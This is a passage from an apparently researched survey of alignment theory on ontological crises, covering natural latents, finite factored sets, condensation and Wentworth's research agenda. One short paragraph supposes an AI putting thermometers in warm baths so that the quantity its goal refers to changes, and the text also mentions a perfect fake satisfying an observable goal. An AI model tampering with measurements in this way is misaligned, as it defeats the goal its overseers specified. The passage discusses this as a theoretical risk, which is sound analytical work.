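Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the data into X₁ and X₂, because what is natural can depend on the division. In the three-bit example, the data consists of two copies of S, plus A and B. If X₁ contained both copies of S, and X₂ contained A and B, the observables would be independent and only a constant would be natural. S would be as real as before, but a goal about it would no longer be guaranteed to translate.

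Scale matters in the same way. The speed of one molecule reveals very little about the temperature of a gas, so temperature is natural over large chunks of gas but not over single molecules. A die's bias likewise shows clearly in 500 rolls but barely in one. Critics conclude that the observer who chooses the scale helps decide which concepts count as natural. *A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* accepts that a latent is natural only relative to a dataset, so people would have to revise their model if, for example, someone painted every tulip blue.

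The choice is partly constrained, however. An agent's sensors and limbs are in particular places, which makes it reasonable to divide the world by place and time. Nearly every division of a gas into large, separate chunks also gives the same temperature, and once two agents share a division, neither can choose which latents are natural over it. But people and an AI might not choose the same division. An AI whose instruments tracked individual molecules would have less use for large chunks, and the theorem gives it no reason to adopt them.

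Some concepts depend on how parts fit together and can't be inferred from any one part. For example, examining only a key or only a lock doesn't show whether the key fits the lock. Information like this is called *synergistic*. The simplest case is whether two independent fair bits match, since knowing one bit doesn't help predict the answer. Likewise, an atom in a dog could just as well be part of a cat, so "dog", a concept people care about, is not redundant across atoms.

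Larger parts can help, since a piece of tissue large enough to contain DNA identifies the species. Dividing by time can also help. If X₁ and X₂ describe the same key and lock on Monday and Tuesday, and neither object has changed, one can tell from either day's record whether the key fits the lock. That makes the fit redundant, so it is a function of every latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂. For a machine with moving parts or a growing animal, one would have to find features that last long enough.

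Another option is to weaken redundancy, requiring only that the latent can be recovered after ignoring any single part. "Dog" satisfies this easily, because nobody needs every atom to recognize a dog. But the condition is weaker than it needs to be, since people can recognize a dog from a small fraction of its atoms, and it gives worse limits on the error. A compromise is to require that the latent can be recovered from most small random samples of the parts, but this is vulnerable to artificial codes that spread information across many parts and hide it from each one. *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* compares natural latents with condensation, another theory of when agents will use the same latent variables.

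### Finding the translation and choosing what to translate

The theorem proves that a function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists, but it doesn't show how to find Bob's latent. If Bob is an AI and his model is an opaque program, Alice still faces the problem that Arbital called an unknown representation. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate must work out which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world. The theorem also requires Bob's model to contain a latent that accounts for everything the observables have in common, but a program that predicts well doesn't have to store this information in one place.

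Finding the latent would be useful to Alice even though she can calculate her own from the observables. A reader in the LessWrong discussion suggested that an AI could gather evidence about a future event and update its latent, from which a person could read the variable they cared about without observing the event. This is close to what the ELK researchers wanted from a reporter. Wentworth and Lorell agreed but expected approximate agreement to be a problem, because the AI's new evidence would change its predictions.

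The same reader noted that people often care about things that ordinary sensors can't determine. Suppose X₁ and X₂ record whether Maria's brother smiles on two different days, and that he is equally happy on both. With the probabilities from Wentworth's problem of pointing to latent variables, his happiness mediates between X₁ and X₂, but one day's record leaves about 0.60 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about it. The theorem then limits the remaining uncertainty to 1.2 bits, which guarantees nothing because there was only 1 bit at the start. Longer records would reduce the error if his face usually showed his feelings, but not if he was good at hiding them.

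The example of Maria's ghosts shows a different gap. Suppose a month of noises at night is enough to tell her whether the ghosts are unhappy, and enough to tell an AI whether the pipes are faulty. If both latents also mediate between one month and the next, both are natural, so each determines the other. Under the theorem, "the ghosts are happy" then translates as "the pipes are sound" with no error. This is correct as a statement about noises, but it translates Maria's values no better than the closest structural match does, because the theorem depends only on a latent's probabilities and not on what she believed the latent to be.

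An AI's actions can also change what a natural latent represents. If several thermometers each determine the temperature, it can be computed from any one reading as long as the thermometers work as they did when the agents built their models. If an AI puts one thermometer in a warm bath, the readings no longer match and the original temperature is no longer redundant across them. If it puts them all in equally warm baths, the readings match again, but the natural latent over them is now the temperature of the water. A natural latent spread over many parts of the world is harder to fake, because the AI has to alter all of them, but a theorem about prediction can't rule this out.

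### Evidence from trained networks

By 2025 there was considerable evidence that learners come to share concepts. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies could not learn new words from a handful of examples unless they had already singled out most of the things a word might mean. Researchers have found apparent representations of human concepts inside neural networks, and people can merge parts of different networks into one that works. Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that modern networks are largely converging on common internal representations. But these networks mostly learn from photographs and text that people produced, and many have similar designs, so they could resemble one another even if there are other good ways to describe the world. Merging is even weaker evidence, because the merged networks usually began as copies of the same one. Google DeepMind also found that AI systems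 organize the visual world differently from people, so the convergence was incomplete in 2025, even for everyday objects.

None of these results tests the theorem directly. To do that, researchers would take two networks that agree about some pair of observables, look for a variable in one of them that satisfies mediation and redundancy, and check whether the other network's variables determine it. In 2026, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* predicted that as two observers' views of an object overlap less, their best shared concept should lose features such as shape or colour one at a time, instead of gradually becoming vaguer. Researchers could test this related prediction on trained networks. Wentworth and Lorell, who developed the theory, warned in the discussion of their paper that anyone trying to apply the results directly to large language models was probably "very deeply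 confused" about natural abstractions, and said that they were still working toward a general theory of agency.

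## 2021 to 2026: work on abstraction by MIRI's own researchers

The theorem about natural latents applies only after someone has divided the data into observables. Scott Garrabrant, who wrote *Embedded Agency* with Demski, wanted a theory that did not start from a given list of variables and published one in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021). Sam Eisenstat, another MIRI researcher, later developed *condensation*, a theory of how to organize information into concepts. Both theories concern the structure of world-models, but neither starts with a goal that must be preserved when the model changes.

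### Loops in time

Garrabrant's motive came from decision theory. An agent chooses an action by predicting its results, so the results seem to cause the choice, even though the choice also causes the results. In *Saving Time* (2021), a post on MIRI's website, he writes that removing such loops had motivated much of his research for several years, and that his main hope was abstraction. "The room will get warmer" is a coarse description of the future, and the position of every air molecule is a full description of the same future. If the coarse description comes before the choice and the detailed events come after it, there is no loop.

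The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the standard tool for reasoning about causes, the causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Garrabrant thought causal graphs handled abstraction badly. A coarse variable is a function of the detailed one, so the obvious arrow runs from the detailed variable to the coarse one, the opposite of the order he needed. Someone could put the coarse variable first and add a copy of it after the detailed one, but then the graph would not determine which copy belonged where.

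In AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), Daniel Filan objected that an agent's guess about the future can be wrong, in which case it isn't a function of what happens. Garrabrant agreed, but thought that exact relations were still useful in high-level models. For example, two calculators are not perfectly reliable copies of each other, but people reasonably treat them as if they were. Garrabrant said his deeper disagreement with Pearl was about what he called "variable non-realism", the view that a variable is nothing more than the information it carries. If two variables always have the same value, he sees no sense in asking which of them a third variable depends on.

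### Factors and histories

Pearl's method infers causes from statistics about a list of variables that someone has to supply, and that person may choose the wrong ones. Garrabrant starts instead with a finite set of possibilities and considers every variable that can be defined on it. Each variable sorts the possibilities into groups, one for each value the variable can take.

A *factorization* is a set of questions for which every combination of answers picks out exactly one possibility. Two bits have four possibilities: 00, 01, 10 and 11. Any two of the questions "What is the first bit?", "What is the second bit?" and "Do the bits match?" form a factorization. The only other factorization consists of the single question "Which of the four is it?" A set of four possibilities therefore has four factorizations, while a set of eight has 1,681.

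The questions in the chosen factorization are called *factors*. The *history* of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. Two variables are *orthogonal* if their histories have no factor in common, and one variable comes *before* another if its history is part, but not all, of the other's. Garrabrant proved that two variables are orthogonal exactly when they are independent in every probability distribution that makes the factors independent. He also proved a version for variables that are independent given a third.

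Under these definitions, a coarse variable is never later than a more detailed version of it, which is the order he wanted. For example, any factors that determine the exact temperature of a room also determine whether it is above 20 degrees.

### A bit sent through a noisy channel

Garrabrant's smallest example uses two bits. For illustration, suppose someone sends a bit that is 1 with probability 0.7, and a noisy channel flips it with probability 0.1. An observer knows the probabilities of the four possible pairs of values, but not which bit came first.

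If the two bits are the only variables, Pearl's method can't determine their order, because an arrow in either direction fits the probabilities. Garrabrant also considers whether the bits match. They match with probability 0.9 whichever bit was sent, but with probability about 0.95 if the received bit is 1 and 0.79 if it is 0. Whether they match is therefore independent of the sent bit but not of the received bit.

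The received bit and whether the two bits match together determine the sent bit, so every factor in the sent bit's history must belong to the history of the received bit or the history of matching. The sent bit is independent of matching, so their histories share no factors, and the sent bit's history must lie inside the received bit's. By the same argument, so must the history of matching, which contains at least one factor because the bits don't always match. The received bit's history therefore contains the sent bit's history and at least one more factor, so the sent bit came first.

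Pearl's method would reach the same conclusion if someone added matching as a third variable. The difference appears when a fourth variable records the whole pair of bits. Pearl's method leaves two variables unconnected if it can find other variables that make them independent. Anyone who knows the pair knows everything else, so the pair makes the remaining three variables independent of one another. Any two of those three also determine both the pair and the remaining variable, which makes those independent as well. The method therefore removes every connection and draws no arrows at all. A factored set has no trouble with the extra variable:

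| Variable | History |
|---|---|
| Sent bit | Sent bit |
| Whether the bits match | Whether the bits match |
| Received bit | Both factors |
| The whole pair | Both factors |

The inference relies on uneven probabilities. If the sent bit were equally likely to be 0 or 1, matching would also be independent of the received bit, and no factored set can represent both independences. Garrabrant describes a similar failure when all four pairs are equally likely. He expects this case to be common among the probabilities that logical induction assigns to mathematical statements, so his theory can't yet be used to infer which of those statements depend on which.

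### Basic concepts and goals

Garrabrant thinks the same reasoning can show which concepts are basic. His example adapts a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A symbol is either 0 or 1 and, independently, either blue or green. Someone could instead call it "bleen" if it is a blue 0 or a green 1, and "grue" otherwise. As long as the probabilities are uneven, one can infer from the data that colour and digit are basic and "grue" is derived from them. This partly defines the natural categories that Arbital's proposal for finding diamond in a learned model had relied on but left undefined. Unlike a natural latent, a basic concept doesn't have to show up in many parts of the world.

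He also suggests counting a simple variable as a good abstraction of a complicated one if someone who knows the simple one would learn nothing more about what the agent cares about from the complicated one. This test gives values a larger role than Wentworth's definition, which referred to whatever was far away. Garrabrant calls the idea "very vague and rough". It also requires the agent's values to be defined already on the current set of possibilities, which an ontological crisis puts in doubt.

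Another part of the theory is closer to the old problem. Situations that look the same may differ in hidden ways, so Garrabrant gives each factored set a function *f* from its states to the worlds an observer could tell apart. Composing *f* with a utility function U on those worlds would give a utility function U∘*f* on the set's states, as in the proposals by de Blanc and Kosoy. Garrabrant doesn't use *f* this way, and a perfect fake could still satisfy a goal about observable differences.

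Scott Garrabrant presents finite factored sets as growing out of embedded agency. In the talk *Finite Factored Sets*, he describes his main strategy as developing a theory of agents embedded in their environment, and the paper cites *Embedded Agency*. For example, the paper proposes a definition of observation for such agents. An agent observes a fact if its choice doesn't affect whether the fact holds and, when the fact doesn't hold, the choice makes no difference to anything the agent cares about. The paper cites none of the work on ontological crises.

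Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues developed the approach further in *Factored space models* (2024). They observe that causal graphs work well when the relevant variables are known and at the same level of abstraction. Their replacement represents both probabilistic and exact relations at every level. Arbital had asked for a model of a half adder that included both the addition and the logic gates. Theories of this kind can include both, since the sum is a less detailed description of the gates' states. But Arbital also wanted the agent to learn from evidence how the levels were related, whereas in a factored set the relation follows from how the variables are defined.

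### Notebooks with tags

Eisenstat, one of Garrabrant's co-authors on that paper, presented his own theory in *Condensation: A Theory of Concepts* (2025). Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains it with a story about an information desk. Visitors ask one or more questions from a known list. The answers are in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and a clerk has to fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. The aim is to minimize the total amount of text fetched.

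Unlike condensation, ordinary compression aims to make the whole record short, and a reader may have to unpack all of it to find one fact. In the 2026 follow-up *Condensation and Relevance*, Demski calls the advantage of condensation "local relevance", meaning that a small part of the information is enough to answer a typical question.

The three independent fair bits from the discussion of natural latents work here too, with one question asking for X₁ = (S, A) and the other for X₂ = (S, B). The table gives the number of bits the clerk has to fetch:

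| Notebooks | X₁ only | X₂ only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One containing S, A and B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| One containing S and A, another containing S and B | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| One each for S, A and B | 2 | 2 | 3 |

No arrangement can do better than the last row, because the answers contain 2, 2 and 3 bits of information. Eisenstat calls an arrangement *perfect* if it reaches this minimum for every set of questions. A separate notebook for S is worthwhile because visitors can ask several questions together. If they asked only one at a time, the arrangement in the middle row would do just as well.

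In the full theory, the notebooks are latent variables and the answers are the variables they explain. A notebook may rely on others that have all its tags and more, since the clerk always fetches those too. For example, anyone who is given the notebook on fluid mechanics also gets the one on differential equations.

### When two arrangements correspond

The main result concerns two people who independently organize the same answers into notebooks. If both arrangements are perfect, each notebook corresponds to a notebook in the other arrangement, provided that each is read together with all the more widely tagged notebooks it may rely on.

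The proviso is needed. Suppose Alice has a notebook for A, while Bob has one that records whether A equals S. Bob's arrangement is also perfect, because anyone who fetches this notebook also fetches S and can work out A. That notebook alone gives no information about A, but Bob's two notebooks together contain the same information as Alice's two. A goal about A would therefore translate into a combination of Bob's concepts, but not into any single one.

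In *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents*, Gillen and Chiang (2026) report the exact conditions for a perfect arrangement. Each answer that a notebook is tagged with must determine the notebook's contents by itself, and the notebooks must be independent of one another apart from what they share through more widely tagged ones. These conditions resemble redundancy and mediation, but they apply to many latent variables at once, each with its own set of observables.

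Suppose a house has three long temperature records, two from the kitchen and one from the bedroom. All three show whether the heating was on, only the kitchen records show whether the oven was on, and the records have nothing else in common. The three records have no natural latent, because a latent would have to include the oven to explain why the kitchen records agree, and the bedroom record doesn't show whether the oven was on. Condensation can use one latent for the heating, tagged with all three records, and another for the oven, tagged with the two kitchen records.

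Gillen and Chiang prove that any natural latent can be turned into a condensation with at most double the error, and that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of the agreement between two condensations. Conversely, for any group of observables, a condensation provides the weaker kind of natural latent, which can be recovered when any one of the observables is missing. It provides an ordinary natural latent if the group has no structure that only some of its members share, as with the two kitchen records. However, the conditions on Bob are stricter for condensation, because its exact correspondence requires both arrangements to be perfect, whereas in Wentworth and Lorell's theorem Alice's latent must be natural but Bob's only has to mediate.

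### Concepts that match only roughly

Perfect condensations are rare, because a single observation seldom determines the latent variables behind it. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) studies *almost perfect* condensation, in which any large enough group of the observations relevant to a latent must nearly determine it. In one example, each observation is the sum of the rolls of two biased dice, and each die contributes to many observations. For suitable numbers of dice and observations, the biases and the latents for whatever is specific to each observation together form an almost perfect condensation.

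If the latents affect sufficiently different sets of observations, two such condensations match one to one. Otherwise, each of one person's latents can be determined from a small group of the other's. Eisenstat illustrates this looser relation with a random walk, a path that moves up or down by one at each step. One person summarizes the path by its position at a point near the middle, then at a point near the middle of each half, and so on. Another does the same with slightly different points. The two summaries share no variables, but a few of the second person's positions are enough to estimate any of the first person's with reasonable confidence. In such a case, a goal about one concept could still carry over, but only as a goal about several concepts together.

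He considers the dice example somewhat artificial and wants more realistic ones. Visual scenes are difficult because their parts vary gradually in size. A latent for a tree's position should be recoverable without examining every branch closely, but if a branch is nearly as large as the tree, ignoring it discards much of the evidence about the tree.

The definition of almost perfect condensation doesn't include the cost of fetching notebooks, and Eisenstat asked how the two were related. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions*, a post written at the Iliad fellowship, partly answers this. If the costs are close to the minimum, then groups of observations nearly determine the latents, and the latents are nearly independent in the required way. The converse holds only under a stronger condition on which groups of observations count as large enough.

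### Condensation and the old problem

Demski compares condensation with Wentworth's research on natural abstractions. According to Gillen and Chiang, Eisenstat's original paper also notes that condensation resembles natural latents. Demski doesn't mention ontological crises, ontology identification or embedded world-models, and neither does Eisenstat in his 2026 post. Shallow Review's survey page *Natural abstractions* lists condensation and factored space models in the same research agenda as Wentworth's work.

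Eisenstat disagrees with Wentworth about what a theory of abstraction should show. According to Demski, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective because it suggests that there is one correct way to represent the world. He would prefer to explain what different agents have in common without assuming this. Demski points out that Eisenstat's mathematics doesn't reflect this preference, since it gives conditions under which there is a correct set of latents. Kirchner's *Elementary Condensation* (2026) likewise summarizes Eisenstat's paper as claiming that there is a right answer to which concepts are in a set of data.

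The theory is still of some use to an agent whose model changes. Demski treats the variables to be explained as questions of interest, which may involve concepts the agent already has. The latents can include information that the old concepts could not express, but together they must still contain the answer to every question on the list. If "Is the room at 20 degrees?" is on the list, the answer must be recoverable from the notebooks however they are reorganized. However, the theory starts with the probabilities of the answers, so an agent that has just adopted quantum physics still has to work out what would count as an answer in its new model.

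Condensation also does not guarantee that an AI will organize its knowledge in this way. Gillen and Chiang consider 36 points on a plane that fall into four clusters. One model predicts each point from all the earlier ones. It describes the whole set perfectly, but to answer a question about a late point, it needs the information about every earlier point. Another model has separate variables for the clusters' positions and shapes, and for most sets of points it uses close to the minimum information needed. A system trained only to predict could end up with either model. Demski suggests applying condensation to the activity inside a trained network, or designing new networks that condense information as they learn.

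Some data can't be condensed well. Suppose two questions each ask for an independent fair bit, and a third asks whether the bits match. Any two of the answers are independent, so no two questions share information that could go into a common notebook. Each question needs its own one-bit notebook, and a visitor who asks all three receives 3 bits, although any two answers determine the third. Garrabrant's theory fails on the same distribution.

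Demski also thinks the rule for fetching notebooks is artificial and hard to justify except by its results. He would prefer a theory that weighed the resources needed to store information against those needed to retrieve it. The current theory leaves out storage and puts no limit on how much the clerk can calculate, although an embedded agent has limited computing power.

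## Continuation or break: the case for each reading

Researchers who study abstraction often cite ontological crises to explain why the subject matters, but few of their theorems involve goals. The work since 2019 could therefore be a continuation of MIRI's work on the same problem with better mathematics, a new research programme that has kept some of the old vocabulary, or MIRI's own agenda with one topic given higher priority. These readings are compatible, since researchers can keep a problem while changing how they study it.

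### The shared form U∘f

Much of the case for continuity is mathematical. If *f* stands for the map that de Blanc called φ and U for the old utility function, a new state *s* is worth:

$$U'(s)=(U\circ f)(s)=U(f(s))$$

Several proposals from 2011 to 2025 either use this formula or supply the *f* that it needs, though *f* may return the value of an old latent variable instead of an old state:

| Proposal | Where *f* comes from | What it assumes |
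|---|---|---|
| De Blanc's translation | A search for the closest match between two finite models | The models are similar, and states that behave alike matter alike |
| Christiano and colleagues' direct translator | Training on questions that people can answer | Training produces a translator and not a simulation of a person |
| Kosoy's refinements | Every hypothesis comes with its own map | One fixed, loosely specified model covers everything that matters |
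| Wentworth and Lorell's theorem | A proof that *f* exists | The models agree about two observables, both latents mediate between them, and either observable determines the old latent |

The shared form is weak evidence of continuation by itself, because anyone who wants to apply an old utility function to new states needs some map back to the old ones. The change in assumptions is more informative. Wentworth and Lorell give conditions under which such a map exists, while de Blanc assumed that it did.

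The map also has to run from the new ontology to the old one. In the dialogue *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda*, Wentworth compares a modern account of oak trees, based on their typical genome, with a medieval one in which all oaks share a mysterious essence. A small sample of oaks is enough to estimate the genome, so if the essence accounts for everything oaks have in common, it must determine the genome. But someone who valued the essence and then adopted modern biology would need to calculate the essence from the genome. They could do this if a sample of oaks would also reveal the essence, as Wentworth supposes it could in principle. If the essence included a blessing that left no trace in any tree, the theorem would not provide an *f* for a goal about it.

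Approximation causes a further difficulty for an agent that acts. Wentworth argues in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) that an approximate goal is safe if the approximation holds everywhere. If the stated utility is always within ε of the true utility, the plan with the highest stated utility has a true utility within 2ε of the best possible.

The theorem about natural latents limits only the average uncertainty about the old latent. In the example of Carol's coin, it allows 0.12 bits, so the best guess at the old latent's value could be wrong up to 6% of the time. That error rate may be acceptable for describing the world, but an agent that searches for the state with the highest U(*f*(*s*)) might find one where the guess is wrong. The theorem supplies an *f* for translating beliefs, but a goal needs an *f* that stays accurate when an agent optimizes for the result.

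### What participants have said about continuity

Wentworth's 2023 plan lists ontological crises among the problems that depend on abstraction, because natural abstractions should stay the same when the lower-level ontology changes. He admits that including them is "kind of a cheap shot" because the word "ontology" is already in the name. Demski recognized Wentworth's version of the pointers problem as the one he had been trying to describe, and Kosoy thought it was very similar to de Blanc's problem.

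The dialogue about Wentworth's agenda took place while Oliver Habryka was evaluating Wentworth for a grant. Habryka began with a deliberately crude summary, that Wentworth was working on "ontology identification/manipulation, just like everyone else these days". He had in mind Christiano's research, some of MIRI's, and parts of the AI company Anthropic's work on interpreting and steering neural networks. Wentworth answered with his theorem, which he hoped would help researchers decode an AI's internal language, state a goal in that language, and later "transport that same goal to a successor AI". This is the problem of an ontological crisis, except that the goal moves to a second AI instead of a second model.

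Soares's view of Wentworth's work is especially useful evidence because Soares wrote MIRI's 2015 report on ontology identification. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (July 2022), he reviewed about a dozen approaches and complained that most of them avoided the main difficulty, but he thought Wentworth's was "trying to attack the actual problem". He understood its aim as identifying an AI's concepts in a way that would survive changes in its ontology, which is close to his own earlier description of ontology identification.

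Soares added that success would be only "step one" toward making an AI pursue the content of a chosen concept. He also doubted that facts about the world determine useful concepts closely enough for people to understand an alien mind. He counted Garrabrant and Kosoy among the few people working on the hard problems, and he still used the diamond maximizer as a measure of progress. Most of the review is imagined conversations, and Soares warned that he had probably misunderstood some of the proposals, so the review is better evidence of his view of the problem than of Wentworth's work.

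Wentworth told AXRP in 2022 that he, Garrabrant and Christiano were "all working on basically the same problem" of what abstraction is and where human ontology comes from. He called this convergent evolution because they had started from very different places. But he had read Yudkowsky's essays at college, followed MIRI's research for years and attended its summer fellows programme in 2019, and he acknowledged that his views had not developed completely independently. Garrabrant was at MIRI, and Christiano had worked with its researchers on reflective oracles. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that anyone studying agents would arrive at the same problem, and better evidence that the later work descends from MIRI's.

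### Designing an agent and studying agents

The case for a break starts with Wentworth's criticism of MIRI. In the first of his annual plans, *The Plan*, he writes that MIRI had been asking "not-quite-the-right-questions, in not-quite-the-right-ways". MIRI wanted to design an AI with certain properties, such as values that stay stable when the AI modifies itself, whereas he wanted to understand agents in general, including bacteria, cats and markets.

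One of Wentworth's examples is MIRI's work on agents that choose by searching for proofs, which nobody would use to understand how *E. coli* makes decisions. Another is "tiling agents", which build successors like themselves. He sees such agents as a starting point for a theory of evolution, in which organisms copy themselves with small errors. MIRI instead studied proof systems that prove things about their successors. Wentworth expects a general theory to be easier to find because researchers can check it against biology, economics and machine learning.

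Both examples come from outside ontology identification, and the criticism applies less well to that topic. Soares and Fallenstein were already considering more than one design when they asked which types of world-model allow ontology identification. Wentworth also thought MIRI's agent foundations team had moved closer to his approach since *Embedded Agency*, and he still called MIRI the best organization for this kind of research.

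A larger difference is who chooses the ontology. The programmers of AIXI-atomic choose a data format and write their goal in it. Wentworth's rule in the 2023 plan is "We Don't Get To Choose The Ontology". He thinks the history of AI supports this rule, because researchers who wrote concepts by hand mostly chose poor ones, while large-scale training let networks find good ones, though in a form people can't easily read.

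Wentworth therefore proposes examining an AI's model before settling on a goal, whereas de Blanc's programmer starts with a goal and has to find it in the model. In Wentworth's plan, which he calls "retargeting the search", researchers would learn to read the AI's concepts, look among them for a suitable goal, and write that goal into whatever part of the AI searches for plans. If the AI has no concept of what people care about, the researchers have a chance to notice before giving it anything to pursue.

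Wentworth turned to the structure of the environment partly because an earlier experiment had failed. He had tested a simple way to find an agent's world-model inside a physical system. He took biologists' equations for how *E. coli* moves toward food and searched them for a naive Bayes model, in which one hidden cause explains several otherwise independent signs. The conditions for a match were linear and therefore easy to solve, but they left the match so underspecified that the result was extremely unstable. De Blanc's method has a similar weakness, because matching structures can leave a goal's meaning undetermined even in a corridor of five cells.

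Wentworth concluded that people rely on further constraints when they recognize an agent. One possible constraint is that the variables in the agent's model correspond to things in its environment. On this account, studying the environment is a response to a difficulty within the old problem, so the change of question looks less like a break.

### Whether the environment supplies the concepts that matter

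Research on the environment can replace the old question only if the things people value are among the concepts that many learners share. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (June 2024), Wentworth guessed that this one issue accounted for most of his known disagreements with Yudkowsky. He thought Yudkowsky expected an AI's concepts to be fundamentally alien, at least where it mattered. Wentworth considered that view about 10% to 20% likely, and agreed that if the view were true, a 99% chance of doom would be reasonable.

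Yudkowsky replied with a narrower claim. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI, but he expected larger differences in concepts connected with what the AI can do, and the largest in *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, an AI that never experiences effort might have no concept of "easy to understand". He considered human values heavily reflective. Separately, he doubted that current training methods could reliably direct an AI at any concept, even one it shared with people, and he thought this was probably the larger source of disagreement.

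If Yudkowsky is right about reflective concepts, a theory of shared concepts could help someone who wants diamonds without translating human values. A reader of Wentworth's 2025 plan similarly objected that love and humour may be natural concepts only for minds built like human ones. Another commenter replied to Yudkowsky that an AI that needs to predict people will probably represent their values, since people act on them. This is a good reason to expect the AI to contain a concept of human values, but the commenter accepted that the AI need not share those values.

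Wentworth answered about a year and a half later that an AI might well have such concepts in order to model people, but not use them the way people do. He first wants a strong AI to do things closer to science and engineering, which shouldn't require many reflective concepts. That makes his plan easier but sets aside the hardest goals, much as MIRI did when it chose diamonds as its example goal.

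### What the later work kept and dropped

The different parts of MIRI's work had different fates:

| Problem or proposal | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Finding a goal's terms in a world-model | ELK and natural latents both continue it |
| Keeping a goal when the model changes | It remains an aim, but most of the theorems leave goals out |
| Multi-level models | They became the main subject |
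| Utility rebinding | Natural latents and condensation have no rule for it, but Armstrong pursued a version |
| Bridge hypotheses | Wentworth's theory has no counterpart, while Kosoy's agents look for their own code in the universe |
| Asking the programmers | The theorems give people no role, but Armstrong's method does |
| Trusting a successor | Wentworth postponed it |
| Decision theory | Wentworth postponed it, while Kosoy made it part of her theory |

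Utility rebinding is less necessary if a goal refers to a natural latent, because the old variable is then a function of the new ones. The theorem doesn't help with cases like carbon-14, where people have to decide what their goal should include. Retargeting the search resembles rebinding, but it replaces the AI's goal instead of preserving it. Shallow Review describes the idea as finding the parts of an AI that act like a utility function and substituting the user's values, expressed in abstractions the AI already has.

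Armstrong stayed closer to the old proposals. In an email that Soares quotes, he writes that an AI's reward function should update at the same time as its world-model. His group tested a small version of this with pictures of faces that had words written on them. In the labelled pictures, the word always matched the expression, so either could explain the labels. Some unlabelled pictures had mismatches, such as a smiling face with "SAD" written on it. The algorithm was supposed to detect that there were two possible goals and request a human label for such a picture. This combines rebinding with asking the programmers, though the model only had to separate two visible features.

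Armstrong said years of work had convinced him that progress now depended more on practical experiments than on philosophy or mathematics. Soares agreed that an AI should ask about ambiguous data, but thought the method revealed little about how to make a very capable AI pursue a chosen concept at all. He thought asking for clarification would be a useful extra safeguard if researchers could solve that problem.

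Bridge hypotheses have largely disappeared for a different reason. The theorem about natural latents starts with observables that both agents already recognize, and condensation starts with a list of questions, so both begin after someone has connected the agent's experiences to the world. Starting there simplifies the mathematics but leaves out much of the problem of naturalized induction.

Wentworth still expects to return to agents that build successors. In the 2023 plan, he estimates that defining precisely what counts as a copy is about 80% of the problem of embedded tiling agents. He considers this a standard question about abstraction, so he plans to work on these agents after the general theory.

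### Whether decision theory was rejected or postponed

World-models and decision theory were already separate topics in MIRI's agenda, so a researcher could concentrate on one without rejecting the other. Demski and Garrabrant kept them separate in *Embedded Agency (full-text version)*, alongside robust delegation and subsystem alignment. But they warned that the complications behind these topics are "very entangled". For example, an environment much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, in which case the agent no longer has a single, well-defined output. A researcher who starts with world-models may therefore run into decision theory anyway.

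Wentworth's argument for starting with abstraction also connects the two topics. He told AXRP that the boundary between an agent and its environment must itself be an abstraction, because physics contains no such boundary. Filan objected that people can study agents without a general theory of abstraction, just as they can define many things without a philosophy of language. Wentworth agreed that physicists had defined force and pressure without one, and that agency might be similar. But researchers were not finding the definition quickly, and he said his work on abstraction was already helping him understand agency. His argument is about the fastest way to understand agency, and it doesn't address whether MIRI's conclusions in decision theory are correct.

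The postponement has continued, however. Wentworth's 2023 list of likely problems to address after abstraction includes tiling agents, corrigibility and semantics but not decision theory, although he says the list is incomplete. By the time of *The Plan − 2025 Update*, the overall plan had changed little, and his main effort had moved from natural latents to finding the next result to build on. He writes that one could argue natural latents are the only rigorous foothold on the core problem so far.

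Wentworth divides the remaining work in two. The "territory-first" approach is to look for physical reasons why some summaries work well, such as the chaotic motion that makes the details of a gas useless for prediction. Natural latents can identify the information that a summary needs, but not how to represent it or which laws connect the high-level variables. The "mind-first" approach is to study how patterns in the environment become part of a trained network, which he thinks is much less well understood. Neither list of open questions includes how an agent should choose, and goals come back in only when researchers use the finished theory to select a target for an AI.

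"A change of emphasis" therefore fairly describes Wentworth's stated position, but his research has had little to do with MIRI's decision theory for years. This separation does not extend to the whole field, since Garrabrant's finite factored sets and Kosoy's theory both address problems of choice.

### What remains of expected utility and causal counterfactuals

Even Wentworth's work uses parts of the standard theory of choice. Both *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* and his account of the pointers problem rely on expected utility and causal counterfactuals. Kosoy also keeps expected utility, in its worst-case form.

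When Filan suggested that human values might be a function from possible worlds to numbers, Wentworth answered that a utility function's inputs are variables in a person's model. The world consisted of quantum fields long before anyone's model included them, so people's values can't originally have been about quantum fields. This explains, in the same framework de Blanc used, why an ontological crisis can happen. The theorem about natural latents doesn't depend on utilities or counterfactuals, so it would still be true if researchers abandoned that framework.

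Wentworth himself has questioned one argument for the framework. Certain *coherence theorems* are supposed to show that an agent must maximize expected utility if nobody can exploit it through a series of trades. Nobody can exploit an ideal financial market this way, but it need not have a utility function, because the trades it accepts can depend on how its wealth came to be distributed.

Suppose, for example, that a market has two traders who together hold 150 Apple shares and 150 Google shares. One always keeps two thirds of her wealth in Apple and the rest in Google, and the other does the reverse. If the trader who prefers Apple has three quarters of the wealth, one Apple share trades for 1.4 Google shares. If the other trader has three quarters, it trades for about 0.71. The total holdings are the same in both cases, so no single utility function over those totals can explain both prices.

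U∘*f* can't represent the preferences of such a market, because there is no single U to combine with *f*. To preserve the market's preferences in a new model, a translator would have to carry over each trader's goal and the distribution of wealth among the traders.
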